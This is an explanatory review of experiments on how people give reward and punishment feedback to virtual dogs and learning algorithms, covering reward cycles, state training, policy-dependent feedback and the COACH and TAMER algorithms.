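Two scoldings followed by four praises are what a dog would get on the six-step route if it set off from the tile beside the house and the teacher only praised and scolded. Of the 39 participants, 35 thought the dog would prefer this to nothing, three thought it would prefer nothing, and one saw no difference. (Whether these answers also rule out a myopic learner is a separate question.)

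Participants evidently thought one shock was worse than two scoldings, although the two had equal value on the slider. In all three rows that allow a comparison, nine or ten fewer people thought the dog would accept the sequence when it began with a shock rather than two scoldings. They gave the harm of scoldings less weight than the slider did, since 25 people expected a dog to like two scoldings and two praises, which add up to zero.

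Ho and colleagues wrote in their 2015 paper that questions like these confirmed that people read the scale as symmetric. This is true on average for one shock and one biscuit, but individuals disagreed a lot. Sixteen people thought the dog would prefer the pair, 16 thought it would prefer nothing, and 7 saw no difference. So if a teacher shocks dogs for entering the garden, the slider numbers may overstate how tempting she thought a loop through the flowers was.

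The 2019 paper deals with this by combining each person's feedback with their answers about dogs. Ho and colleagues examined five loops. Three go back and forth between neighboring path tiles, and each counted as positive if the participant rewarded both steps. The other two pass through the garden. For these, Ho and colleagues translated the ratings back into words, treating any rating within 0.05 of −0.5 as a scolding, and then looked up whether that participant thought a dog would like the resulting sequence.

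Suppose someone's ratings give a dog one scolding and three praises on the four-step loop. None of the eight questions covers exactly that sequence. But if she said a dog would accept *two* scoldings for three praises, she must also think it would accept one, so the loop counts.

By this method, 36 of the 39 participants "knowingly" produced at least one positive reward cycle. This judgment-based count doesn't depend on the slider's numbers for praise and scolding, or on an assumed discount rate. The 2015 paper also reports 36 out of 39, but that is the number of people whose slider ratings on the six-step route added up to more than zero.

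Ho and colleagues rightly put "knowingly" in quotation marks. A participant who creates a loop and later says that a dog would enjoy the feedback has the beliefs she needs to see the problem, but she may never have connected them. She also compared the feedback with nothing, whereas a dog on the tile beside the house would compare it with going inside. Some participants may have thought that a dog would like the loop but prefer the house. The calculation with the simulated dog includes the option of going home, so the two analyses compensate for each other's weaknesses fairly well.

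### Rewarding the right step or the right tile

Ho and colleagues next grouped participants who gave similar feedback. They left out the two steps that start from the house, where the lesson has already ended, and compared people on the other 22 ratings. This produced two large groups, of 15 and 16 people, and some smaller groups containing the other eight.

The group of 15 gave roughly the feedback that the communication hypothesis predicts, rewarding correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. The group of 16 rewarded a dog for stepping onto any path tile, even if it was walking away from the house, and punished it for stepping into the garden. Ho and colleagues had not expected this pattern, which they call *state training* because the feedback depends on the kind of tile the dog reaches and not on whether the step was correct.

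State training creates worse cycles than action-signaling feedback. An action-signaling teacher scolds backward steps, so a dog has to accept some punishment before it can collect more praise. A state trainer rewards every step on the path, even if the dog is pacing back and forth. If the trainer gives +0.5 for each step along the path and +1 for entering the house, pacing forever is worth more than going in for any γ above 0.5. The garden loop in the earlier example became worthwhile only at about 0.83, so a dog can exploit a state trainer with very little patience.

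A state trainer's feedback isn't good for an action-signaling learner either. On the second tile of the path, she praises the dog both for going up toward the house and for going down toward the start. Unless she praises the forward step more, the simple action-signaling learner can't tell which one she wants. It learns to stay out of the garden, but it may not learn to follow the path to the house.

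Ho and colleagues suggest two explanations. State trainers may be teaching in stages, starting with "stay on the path" and leaving the rest for later. Or they may assume that the dog already divides the yard into path and garden, and use feedback to tell it which kind of ground is allowed. A dog that thinks in these terms could learn about all four garden tiles from one scolding, whereas the learners in the two models must learn about each tile separately. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Teaching in stages seems slightly odd when the dog takes one step and never reappears, but people may have imagined further lessons.

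Some of the state trainers may have misunderstood the task. Before they started, participants described in their own words what they were supposed to teach, and five of the 16 state trainers did not mention going to the house. Ho and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding doesn't explain the pattern. This seems right for the other 11, but the five who may have misunderstood are nearly a third of the group.

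The group sizes also depend on how one measures similarity. The 2019 analysis summed the absolute differences between two people's ratings. In 2015, Ho and colleagues had used straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which gives more weight to a few large disagreements, and had found groups of 17, 17 and 5. At least three people therefore changed groups. Either way, fewer than half of the participants gave the feedback that the communication hypothesis predicted. The reinforcement hypothesis did far worse, since the 2015 paper identifies only one person, in the group of five, whose feedback looked suited to a reward-maximizing learner.

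The evidence against incentives is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular kind of signal. State training can still be communication in a loose sense, as a message about where the dog may walk, but the action-signaling model was not designed for that kind of message.

Experience with dogs or children did not seem to stop people from rewarding a dog for wandering back and forth. In Ho's *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, about a third of the participants owned a dog and about a third had children, but neither predicted whether someone used action-signaling or state training. People who had spent more time around dogs gave slightly more profitable feedback on the six-step route (a correlation of 0.33). Participants' average confidence that their strategy would work on a real dog was 5.46 on a seven-point scale.

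Ho suggests that the habit may be innate, but acknowledges in a footnote that experience might only confirm what people do anyway. The study had 39 people and made many comparisons, so neither the lack of differences nor the one modest correlation is strong evidence. It is still a little surprising that time spent with real dogs, which are good at finding ways to get more treats, didn't visibly teach people to avoid these loops.

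### Shocks and biscuits against words

The slider in Experiment 1a mixes textbook reinforcers, such as shocks and biscuits, with spoken praise ("Good dog!"). A participant might have used praise to tell the dog it was on the right track and saved the biscuits as a real incentive. Adding up three praises and a shock would then combine messages with incentives, and the total wouldn't mean much.

In Experiment 1b, Ho and colleagues repeated the study with 80 new people and separated physical from verbal feedback. Half used a physical scale, with a shock and a tap as punishments and a rub and a biscuit as rewards. The other half used a verbal scale of harsh scolding, scolding, praise and strong praise. Ho and colleagues rewrote the questions about dogs' preferences to match, so people with the physical scale judged, for example, whether a dog would accept two taps for four rubs.

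The labels made no detectable difference. By the judgment-based method, 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal scale produced a positive reward cycle. Cycles that stay on the path appeared in the feedback of 28 people with the physical scale and 27 with the verbal one. Cycles through the garden appeared in the feedback of 27 and 22 people, a difference that could easily be chance. The numerical ratings differed by about 0.03 on average.

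With 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. But people who had only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits did not avoid loops, and if anything produced slightly more of them. This makes it hard to argue that the loops in Experiment 1a came from people treating praise as mere talk, because in that case people who couldn't use praise should have avoided them.

People handed out biscuits in the same pattern as praise, but this isn't enough to show that they meant the biscuits as messages. The same pattern would appear if they thought of both as payments and planned badly. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that communicates but costs the offender nothing to work as well as one that imposes a cost. This fits the idea that people don't see the shock itself as what teaches. But every shock in Experiment 1b was a picture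 on a screen, and people might distinguish more carefully between a shock and a harsh word if they had to press the button on a real collar.

### Dogs without a history

Each dog in both experiments took a single step, received feedback and disappeared, so no dog walked in a loop. Ho and colleagues built the loops afterward by joining ratings that a participant had given to different dogs. A "cycle" here is therefore a prediction of what would happen if the participant always responded to the same step in the same way.

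Many teachers wouldn't reward the same action the same way every time. An owner might give her dog a biscuit the first time it walks up the path and nothing the tenth time. Participants who saw 24 apparently untrained dogs may have given each one the reward they would give a beginner. They also never saw a dog exploit their feedback, so they had no reason to correct that feedback.

Ho reports that 46% of the participants said they had changed how much they rewarded or punished during the experiment. For these people, the total for a route may combine a generous early rating with a less generous later one. Every participant saw the steps in a random order, so this drift shouldn't raise or lower the average for the six-step route, but it makes the loops found in any one person's ratings less certain.

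Ho and colleagues acknowledge the missing history and point out that leaving it out let every participant respond to exactly the same steps. They could therefore compare people directly and map each person's feedback over the whole yard. A single dog that learns would soon have stopped visiting most of the yard.

### A slider that stops at +1

A teacher who thinks of rewards as incentives might want to give a very large reward for reaching the house. But the slider's maximum is a few treats, worth only twice as much as a "Good dog!", so people may have wanted to set up proper incentives and been unable to.

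A higher maximum reward would have helped with moderately patient dogs, but not with the most patient ones. In the earlier example, a reward of 2.1 at the house would have sent Fido indoors at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 the teacher would have needed almost 25. If the dog doesn't discount future rewards at all, no final reward is large enough, because the dog can go around the loop first and still collect the same reward at the end.

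The teacher also doesn't need a higher maximum reward, because she can make the intermediate rewards smaller. If she gives +1 for reaching the house, +0.1 for every other correct step and −0.5 for every wrong one, no loop in the yard yields more reward than going home, whatever the discount rate. An action-signaling dog could learn from the same feedback, because a small reward still marks a step as correct, though the dog would need more repetitions to be sure. Hardly anyone gave feedback like this, although the slider allowed it and it would have suited both kinds of learner.

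Limits on feedback can matter more when a learner has expectations that the teacher must overturn, which the dogs in Experiment 1a did not. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a later dog-training task that also used a slider from −1 to +1. The dog started right next to its door, and people had to teach it to come home from every tile in a row of four. This meant first driving it away from the door and then undoing that lesson. Chuang and colleagues note that if the early feedback is too strong, finishing the job may "be impossible given feedback with finite limits". Their participants did best with learners that had a small discount rate.

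The marks on the slider may have mattered more than its maximum. In Experiment 1a, 79% of responses were within 0.05 of one of the five marks. There was no mark between doing nothing and praise, so a participant who wanted to give a small reward had to choose an unlabeled point. Staying near the marks could have inflated the rewards for intermediate actions and made loops more common. But "doing nothing" was also labeled and was the slider's starting position, so a teacher who didn't want to reward intermediate actions could have left the slider where it was.

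## How feedback changes as the learner improves

Fido's owner may reward every correct step on the first day and then stop once Fido knows the way. If teachers generally do this, the loops in Experiment 1 matter much less. A reward-maximizing dog might circle the yard for a few days, but by the end of training the only reward left would be the biscuit in the house, so he would go inside to get it. The owner's feedback would then work as a set of incentives, even though it was too generous at first.

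Ho and colleagues acknowledge that Experiment 1 would be weaker evidence against reinforcement if people's feedback no longer contained cycles by the time the dog had learned the task. That experiment couldn't rule this out because no dog appeared twice, so they had people teach a single dog over several days. They looked mainly at rewards for intermediate actions, because a dog that knows the way no longer takes the wrong steps that would earn a punishment.

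### A dog that improves on schedule

In Experiment 2a, 37 people each trained one dog for eight game days. Ho and colleagues left three others out of the analysis because of technical problems. The dog started at the bottom left every day, and the day ended when it entered the house or had taken six steps. Participants were told that the dog would later do the task three times on its own and that they would earn a bonus of up to 75 cents depending on how well it did, but everyone received the full amount.

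The feedback had no effect on the dog, because Ho and colleagues had scripted its steps, and everyone saw the same ones. The dog did badly on Days 1 and 2, then had a 55% chance of taking the correct step on Day 3 and a 90% chance on Days 4 and 5. On Days 6 and 7 it made no mistakes. On Day 8 it walked the six-step loop from Experiment 1.

Participants seem to have believed they were teaching the learner. They rated its responsiveness at 3.45 out of 5 on average, and nobody chose "not responsive at all". All 37 rated their own training above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

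On Day 8, people gave the dog an average of +0.67 for the loop (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.06). This was clearly positive, though lower than the +1.20 given for the same steps in Experiment 1. Ho and colleagues (2015) report that 24 of the 37 participants gave a positive total, compared with 36 of 39 in Experiment 1. Rewards for intermediate actions fell by about 0.03 a day and were still about 0.65 on the last day, more than a "Good dog!". People also gave more for steps closer to the house.

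### Seven perfect days

Two days of perfect behavior may be too few to convince a teacher that the dog has learned. In Experiment 2b, Ho and colleagues gave 41 new people a dog that behaved perfectly from Day 5 to Day 11 and walked the loop on Day 12. This time the total reward for the loop averaged only +0.19 (confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55), which was not distinguishable from zero. Rewards for intermediate actions fell by about 0.05 a day but were still about 0.43 on Day 12.

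The evidence against reinforcement is weakest here. On the only loop the experiment measured, the average teacher gave a well-trained dog almost no net reward. The rewards may also have been disappearing, and if they had kept falling at the same rate, they would have reached zero after about nine more days.

Although the average was near zero, the reported test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 1.2, so many people's loops must still have totaled well above zero, and many others' well below.

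Ho and colleagues reply that the yard has other loops besides the six-step one, and these may still have given the dog a net reward. A rough calculation supports them. The six-step loop's three correct steps, at 0.43 each, add up to about 1.3, so its other three steps must have totaled about −1.1. If people also gave 0.43 for leaving the garden and punished the two garden steps equally, each garden step received about −0.77. The shorter loop from the tile beside the house has three rewarded steps and only one garden step, so it would give about +0.5 per round. With a discount rate of γ = 0.99, looping forever would be worth more than 12, while the most the teacher can give at the house is 1. At γ = 0.9, looping would be worth about 0.8, so the dog would go inside. A very patient dog could therefore still have exploited the average feedback on Day 12, but a moderately patient one probably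 could not.

Their other reply is that a teacher who thinks in terms of incentives could easily have cut the intermediate rewards enough to make the loop's total reward negative. The dog did everything right for a week, yet participants cut those rewards only until the total was about zero. This is a fair point, but the dog never exploited anyone's feedback before Day 12, so participants had no particular reason to look for a loop.

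In Experiment 2b, people lowered the reward for entering the house along with the rewards on the path. Only the rewards on the path make loops attractive, so this is another reason to doubt that people were redesigning incentives.

### How closely teachers follow the dog's progress

A teacher can adjust her feedback to the dog's progress only if she notices it. After each day, participants rated the dog's ability and, from Day 2 on, its improvement since the day before. Their ability ratings closely matched the dog's scripted chance of taking a correct step, with average correlations of 0.95 in Experiment 2a and 0.93 in Experiment 2b. Their improvement ratings matched less well, with average correlations of 0.44 and 0.49.

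The high correlations for ability are weaker evidence that people were watching the dog than they seem, because its ability only ever rose or stayed level. Someone who paid no attention and raised their rating by the same amount every day would have reached a correlation of about 0.92 over the first seven days of Experiment 2a, and about 0.96 over the first five days of Experiment 2b. The lower correlations for improvement are better evidence, since the dog improved in jumps that a steady guess would not have matched. Ho and colleagues suggest that people need to see more of a learner's actions to judge improvement than to judge ability. It is a bit unclear how well people judged improvement in Experiment 2a, because the 2015 paper gives a correlation of 0.85 and the 2019 paper gives 0.44.

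### Praising and scolding the same step

Teachers who keep track of how good the learner is may judge each step against what they have come to expect. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this directly in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They call feedback *policy-dependent* if a teacher responds differently to the same action in the same state depending on the learner's current policy.

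Their participants, also from Mechanical Turk, trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They learned beforehand that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of each. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left, while a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

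Each participant then gave feedback on three walks, using a slider from −50 to +50. The dog behaved according to its label on the first two walks. On the third, every dog took the alright route. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback for the first step of the third walk, which was the same step from the same tile in all three groups.

| Dog's behavior on the first two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
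|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it came from a dog that used to trample the green tiles, and to punish it otherwise. The group with the bad dog differed reliably from each of the other two groups, which did not differ reliably from each other. The finding that people rewarded the bad dog's step is somewhat fragile, because the mean of +9.8 was significant only in a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the paper doesn't state how many people took part. The difference between the groups is more secure.

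This result is hard to explain with the simple action-signaling model. The step to the left was never part of the fastest permitted route, so a teacher who only marks actions as correct or incorrect would have punished it in all three groups. Instead, people seem to have treated it as progress when the dog had been doing something worse.

### The advantage function

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning called the *advantage function*:

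A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here π is the learner's current policy. Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then following π. The reward-maximizing learner's Q was instead the value of taking *a* and then making the best possible choices. V^π(s) is the average value of following π from state *s*. The advantage is Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), so it measures how much better or worse an action is than the learner's usual behavior.

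Suppose Fido can go home through the flowers (worth 2), by a long detour (worth 6) or by the short path (worth 10). The table shows the advantage of each route for dogs with different habits.

| Fido's current habit | Flowers (2) | Detour (6) | Short path (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0 | +4 | +8 |
| Detour | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Short path | −8 | −4 | 0 |

A teacher who followed this table would praise a dog that usually tramples the flowers for taking the detour, and scold a dog that usually takes the short path for doing the same. MacGlashan and colleagues call this strategy *policy shaping*. She would also give more praise for bigger improvements. And as Fido took the short path more often, she would praise it less, because she would come to expect it. If he currently takes the short path half the time and the detour half the time, his average is 8 and the short path earns +2, which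 falls to 0 once he always takes it.

The advantage function therefore predicts that rewards will fade, but it does not match the data in detail. It predicts 0 for a dog that repeats its usual detour, yet people gave the alright dog −18.3, the lowest mean of the three groups. Perhaps they were annoyed that it hadn't learned anything from two rounds of feedback. In Experiment 2b, the function also predicts close to 0 for a correct step by a dog that has had seven perfect days, but people still gave about 0.43.

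Advantage feedback also fails to explain the loops. In a yard where each step leads to a known tile, the advantage of a step equals the task's own reward for it plus γV^π(s′) − V^π(s), where s′ is the tile it leads to. This is potential-based shaping, with the learner's current value of each tile as its potential. Without discounting, the value terms cancel around a loop and leave only the task's own rewards, which in Fido's yard total zero or less because only the house has a positive reward. A teacher who gave exact advantages to a dog with fixed habits would therefore never create a positive reward cycle. People created many in Experiment 1, so their feedback can't have been purely a comment on improvement. They seem to reward correctness as well.

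This also affects how we should interpret Experiment 2b. A teacher who has never thought about incentives may still find correct steps less remarkable as the dog improves. By the end, she would give almost nothing for correct steps and punish lapses, which leaves no loop worth exploiting. We would therefore expect the near-zero total on Day 12 whether teachers are commenting on progress or managing incentives. The result weakens the case against reinforcement but provides little evidence that teachers use it.

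### How COACH uses feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each step turned out than expected. The algorithm uses this estimate to adjust the actor. COACH replaces the critic with the teacher's feedback.

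The actor's policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ, which determine how likely it is to take each action. After an action *a* in state *s* and feedback *f*, COACH changes them by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Moving θ in the direction of the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes the action more likely, and the learning rate α sets the size of the change. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, negative feedback moves it the opposite way, and zero feedback leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a), the current probability of the action, corrects for the learner trying some actions more often than others.

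Suppose a single number sets the probability that Fido goes up rather than down from a tile, through a standard S-shaped formula, and α is 1. If his chance of going up is 50% and he gets +0.5 for doing so, it rises to about 56%. If his chance were already 90%, the same praise would raise it by less than half a percentage point.

COACH doesn't add up future feedback, so nothing pushes it to go in loops to collect praise. MacGlashan and colleagues show that it settles on a locally best policy, one that no small change would improve, if the feedback matches the advantage function on average. This still holds if the teacher adds an amount that depends on the state but not on the action. An owner who praises everything Fido does on a given tile a little too much would do no lasting harm, because the extra praise favors no action in the long run. This matters for people like those in Experiment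 2b, who keep praising a dog that already knows the way. To match the advantage function, however, the teacher must know the learner's current policy, which in practice she has to estimate by watching.

When used on a robot, COACH applies feedback to slightly earlier actions, because people respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to comment on. It also keeps a fading record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace, so that one reward can strengthen a whole sequence.

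MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller that sent +1, +4 or −1. The robot learned five behaviors, such as following a ball and moving back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. TAMER, an earlier algorithm that picks the action it predicts will get the highest feedback from the teacher, learned the three simpler behaviors but not the two that built on earlier lessons.

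They then set up a case where fading praise made TAMER unlearn a behavior. They gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near the ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they put out both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, and they gave it one ordinary reward. It then drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the reward TAMER predicted for staying still, so TAMER lowered that prediction below its prediction for driving forward. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes staying still more likely.

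This illustrates well why a machine should not treat the amount of praise as a fixed score. It is limited as a comparison of the two algorithms, because the teacher was one of the paper's authors and deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to deep neural networks, with the teacher still in the critic's role. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classifies COACH as guidance for updating the policy, whereas TAMER replaces the task's reward with predicted human feedback.

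### Progress, weaning or fatigue

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that teachers might give less feedback over time because they are tired. Fatigue can't explain their own result, since all three groups had given feedback on two walks before the step that mattered. It doesn't fit Experiment 2b very well either. A bored participant should leave the slider near "doing nothing" for good and bad steps alike, but people still punished the dog heavily when it walked into the garden on Day 12, though the lapse may have regained their attention. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How Humans Teach Agents*, studied how often people give feedback and included a learner that performed worse when its teacher's feedback became less frequent. Mistakes can prompt teachers to resume giving feedback, so a teacher who has stopped isn't necessarily tired.

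Weaning is harder to distinguish from policy dependence. In 2015, Ho and colleagues suggested that some teachers were trying to "wean" the dog off rewards, presumably so that it would keep up the behavior without them. Animal trainers do this deliberately, and MacGlashan and colleagues relate diminishing praise to the reward schedules of behavior analysis. Weaning fits a teacher who thinks in terms of reinforcement. But the dog improved over the days in both of Ho's experiments, so the rewards would look the same whether teachers were withdrawing them on purpose or losing interest in routine success. The dog in Experiment 2b relapsed on Day 13, which might have helped to separate the two explanations, but the analysis of rewards stops at Day 12.

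Policy dependence is the better explanation overall, because it accounts for both the fading and the reward MacGlashan's bad dog got for a mediocre step, which has nothing to do with weaning. But the effect may be partly perceptual. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, ran six trials in which 900 online workers in total rated videos of programs playing Atari games. In all three games they tested, people rated a moderately skilled player higher after watching a weak one and lower after watching an expert. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. The workers were not teaching the player, so they had no message to send it.

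A contrast effect could produce much of MacGlashan's result. It explains Experiment 2b less convincingly, because rewards there kept falling while the dog did the same thing every day. Ramesh and colleagues report preliminary results from one game, Pong, in which the effect appeared for players at 40% and 60% of their training but not at 80%.

The simple action-signaling model can't represent any of these explanations. In that model, the feedback a learner expects for an action depends only on whether the action is correct, so a correct step should get the same response on Day 3 and Day 11. The learner can handle fading praise, but it does worse with policy shaping. If a teacher gives +0.5 for a detour early on and −0.5 for it later, the two rewards cancel and the learner is back where it started, even though the teacher meant that the detour was an improvement at first but was no longer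 good enough.

Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that their model did not fully explain the diminishing rewards, and suggested adding the teacher's beliefs about what the learner already knows. Their 2019 paper sketches a similar extension, in which feedback depends on both whether an action is correct and how competent the teacher thinks the learner is. Silence after a correct step could then mean "you know this already". Teachers who fade their rewards in this way would still be communicating, but their feedback would convey more than whether an action was correct.

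Recent machine learning work has mostly assumed that teachers' standards shift. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used recorded feedback from 50 people who had guided software through three visual tasks, including bowling and a treasure hunt. They propose that people first reward a learner for trying and later expect results. Their evidence is a set of plots in which similar stretches of behavior received very different ratings, but distracted or inconsistent teachers would also produce this pattern. To account for shifting standards, they compare ratings only within windows of about five seconds, assuming that a teacher's standards hardly change in that time.

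## What happens when people train live learning algorithms

The dog in Experiment 2 improved on a fixed schedule whatever its teacher did, so praise could not teach it the wrong behavior. In Experiment 3, Ho and colleagues replaced the schedule with algorithms that learned from the teacher's feedback. If a teacher's praise made walking in circles rewarding overall, her dog could learn to do it, and she could respond by changing her feedback.

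A failure to train such a dog would mean little if no feedback could have trained it in the time allowed. But in the simulations described earlier, the incentive-minded teacher eventually trained all six of the learners used here. Ho and colleagues also used simulations to choose starting values that left the reward maximizers trainable within the limits of the experiment. These results show only that success was possible. People may still have found it hard because, unlike simulated teachers, they can get bored or press the wrong button.

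Experiments 3a, 3b and 3c each had 180 participants from Mechanical Turk, and each participant trained one learner for ten game days. A day ended when the learner reached the goal or had taken ten steps. Five buttons (shock, scold, do nothing, praise and biscuit) replaced the slider, because people had mostly stayed near its marks. Participants knew the dog would learn from their feedback, and they read that their bonus depended on how well it did alone afterward.

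In Experiment 3a, the dog took the step it rated best 80% of the time and a different step at random otherwise. These random steps help a learner explore, but they make it harder for a teacher to see what the learner has learned. In Experiment 3b, the dog always took the step it rated best. Experiment 3c brought back the random steps and replaced the dog with a child.

### The six learners

Four of the learners were reward maximizers, two of them model-free and two model-based. The model-free learners used Q-learning, a standard algorithm. After each step, they moved their estimate of that step's value 90% of the way toward the teacher's feedback plus the discounted value of the best next step. They also applied part of each correction to the steps just before it, so that they didn't have to repeat the whole walk to learn from it.

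The model-based learners started with a correct map of the yard and only had to learn what reward the teacher gave for each step. After every button press, they recalculated the best route from every tile.

Each kind came in a neutral and an optimistic version. The neutral learners initially predicted no reward for any step. The optimistic model-based learner predicted a biscuit, worth +1, for every step it hadn't tried, and the optimistic model-free learner started with a value of +3.5 for every step.

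These starting values strongly affect how Fido responds to a reward. Suppose a model-free Fido enters the house for the first time and gets a biscuit, the best feedback available. The lesson ends there, so no later reward affects the calculation. If Fido is neutral, his estimate for entering the house rises from 0 to 0.9, so he will favor entering it again. If he is optimistic, the same biscuit lowers his estimate from 3.5 to 1.25. He still expects 3.5 from steps he hasn't tried, so the next day he is likely to try something else.

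This kind of optimism is a common way to make a learner explore. The learner keeps trying new steps until each proves worse than expected, which helps it eventually find the best policy. A neutral learner tends to settle for the first thing that earns a reward.

The last two learners were action-signaling learners. Both used the Bayesian rule described earlier but started with different assumptions about what a teacher might want. One had a *uniform prior*, which gave all 2,592 policies equal probability. The other had a *state-reward prior*, which included only the 398 policies that would be best if each tile were worth +1, 0 or −1.

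The state-reward prior is a sensible guess about a teacher who wants the dog in some places and not in others, and it has worked well in other tasks. In this yard, though, it is misleading at first. When the teacher praises a step along the path, the algorithm infers that the path itself may be a good place to be. The teacher then has to show that the path is only a way to reach the house.

### Staying on the path and going inside

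People taught all six learners to stay on the path. In the last four days of Experiment 3a, Ho and colleagues detected no difference between the learners in how often they stood on a path tile, and the same was true in Experiment 3c. In Experiment 3b, the action-signaling dogs almost never left the path. The odds that a reward-maximizing dog was on a path tile were about 27 to 1, though this estimate is very imprecise. The optimistic dogs strayed more than the neutral ones.

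Getting the dog into the house was much harder. Ho and colleagues counted a day as a success if the dog arrived in fewer than seven steps, which means four or six because every trip home on this grid takes an even number. The measure is slightly generous because it can count a dog that cuts through the flowers, a route that also takes as few as four steps. But stricter and looser cutoffs gave similar results, and few dogs spent much time in the garden by then.

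Ho's thesis reports an earlier version of Experiment 3a, with 118 participants and no optimistic learners, that shows the size of the gap. By the end of training, an action-signaling dog on the tile beside the house went inside about 80% of the time, the most its random steps allowed. A model-free dog did so about half the time, and for the model-based dogs going inside never became the dominant choice. When they didn't go inside, the model-free and model-based dogs walked back along the path or down through the garden, and then collected praise for returning.

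The 2019 paper uses logistic regression to compare the learners, a statistical model of how the odds of success depend on the learner and the day. The table gives its main estimates. The first number in each cell is the estimated difference at the start of training, and the second is how much that difference changed per day. Positive numbers favor the learner named first.

| Comparison | 3a: dog, random steps | 3b: dog, no random steps | 3c: child, random steps |
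|---|---|---|---|
| Action-signaling vs. reward-maximizing | 0.35, then +0.07 | 1.71, then +1.03 | 0.40, then +0.11 |
| Model-based vs. model-free | −0.48, then +0.04* | −5.21, then +0.19* | −0.79, then +0.13 |
| Neutral vs. optimistic reward maximizers | 0.44, then −0.02* | 2.00, then +0.20* | −0.36, then +0.15 |
| Uniform vs. state-reward prior | 0.57, then −0.08* | 1.38, then −0.41* | 0.39, then −0.10 |

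*An asterisk marks a daily change that the experiment could not distinguish from zero.*

The main result, in the top row, is that people in all three experiments did better with action-signaling learners from the start, and the gap widened with practice. In Experiment 3a it grew from 0.35 to about 1.05 by Day 10, and in Experiment 3c from 0.40 to about 1.5.

These numbers are differences in log-odds, so they can't be read as percentages. Their size also depends on how Ho and colleagues weighted the six conditions, which they don't report, so the direction and the growth are easier to interpret than the size. The estimates for Experiment 3b are much larger partly because its dogs take no random steps, so a dog that has learned the route walks it every day. In Experiment 3a, even a perfectly trained dog takes four correct steps in a row only about 41% of the time.

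The bottom row fits the expected effect of the state-reward prior. The prior made the learner harder to teach at first, but the paper reports that this learner eventually learned the task just as well. In Ho's earlier version of Experiment 3b, nearly everyone training a uniform-prior dog had it walking the route perfectly by the second day.

### Why better reward maximizers were harder to train

With the simulated incentive-minded teacher, the model-based learners typically learned faster than the model-free ones, as we would expect of learners that can plan. With human teachers, the order reversed in Experiments 3a and 3b. A dog that can plan a route to a biscuit in the house can also plan a route around a loop. After seeing just once that a teacher praises three steps of the loop and mildly scolds the fourth, a model-based dog can work out that circling brings more reward than going home,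 if it values later rewards enough.

A model-free dog has to find the loop by chance and try it several times. If it is also neutral, it may never do so. Once it has entered the house and received its biscuit, it expects more from entering again than from anything it hasn't tried, so it goes in. It looks well trained to its teacher, but it is doing the task because it has failed to discover something better. Ho and colleagues put "learn" in quotation marks for this reason. They argue that if people designed their feedback for reward maximizers, better reward maximizers should have been easier to train, but they were mostly harder to train.

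This is a good argument, but two results complicate it. The first is that people rarely succeeded in training the optimistic model-free dogs. In Ho's earlier version of Experiment 3b, only 2 of the 30 people who trained one ever saw it reach the house in four steps, compared with 10 of the 25 who trained optimistic model-based dogs. If skill at collecting rewards were the only obstacle, the dogs that could plan should have been the hardest to train. A more likely explanation is that the optimistic model-free dogs were still exploring. The yard has 22 possible steps outside the house, a dog may need to try each of them several times before its optimistic estimates fall, and ten days allow at most 100 steps. Some of the failures in these experiments may therefore be due to slow learning rather than loops. The simulated teacher did eventually train such learners, but people's feedback was less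 consistent.

The second complication is Experiment 3c, in which the model-based children started out behind the model-free ones but improved faster. If we take the estimates in the table at face value, the initial difference of −0.79 shrinks by 0.13 a day, so the model-based children catch up around Day 6 or 7 and are ahead by the end. The neutral children also started behind the optimistic ones and overtook them by about Day 3. Ho and colleagues report the faster improvement but still say that people were less successful with the model-based children, which is true at the start of training but doubtful by the end.

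A straight-line trend fitted to ten days is too rough to prove that the order reversed. But Experiment 3c used the same algorithms as Experiment 3a, so the evidence that planning makes a learner harder to train comes mainly from the two experiments with dogs. The gap between action-signaling learners and reward maximizers appeared in all three experiments.

### Whether teachers adapted

A teacher who treats rewards as incentives should praise intermediate actions less when she sees her dog going in circles to get that praise. Ho and colleagues compared the rewards people gave for the first three correct steps and concluded that people did not do this. In Experiment 3a, the estimated difference in rewards between action-signaling learners and reward maximizers was −0.002, on a scale where praise is worth 0.5. In Experiment 3c, the rewards did not detectably depend on the learner.

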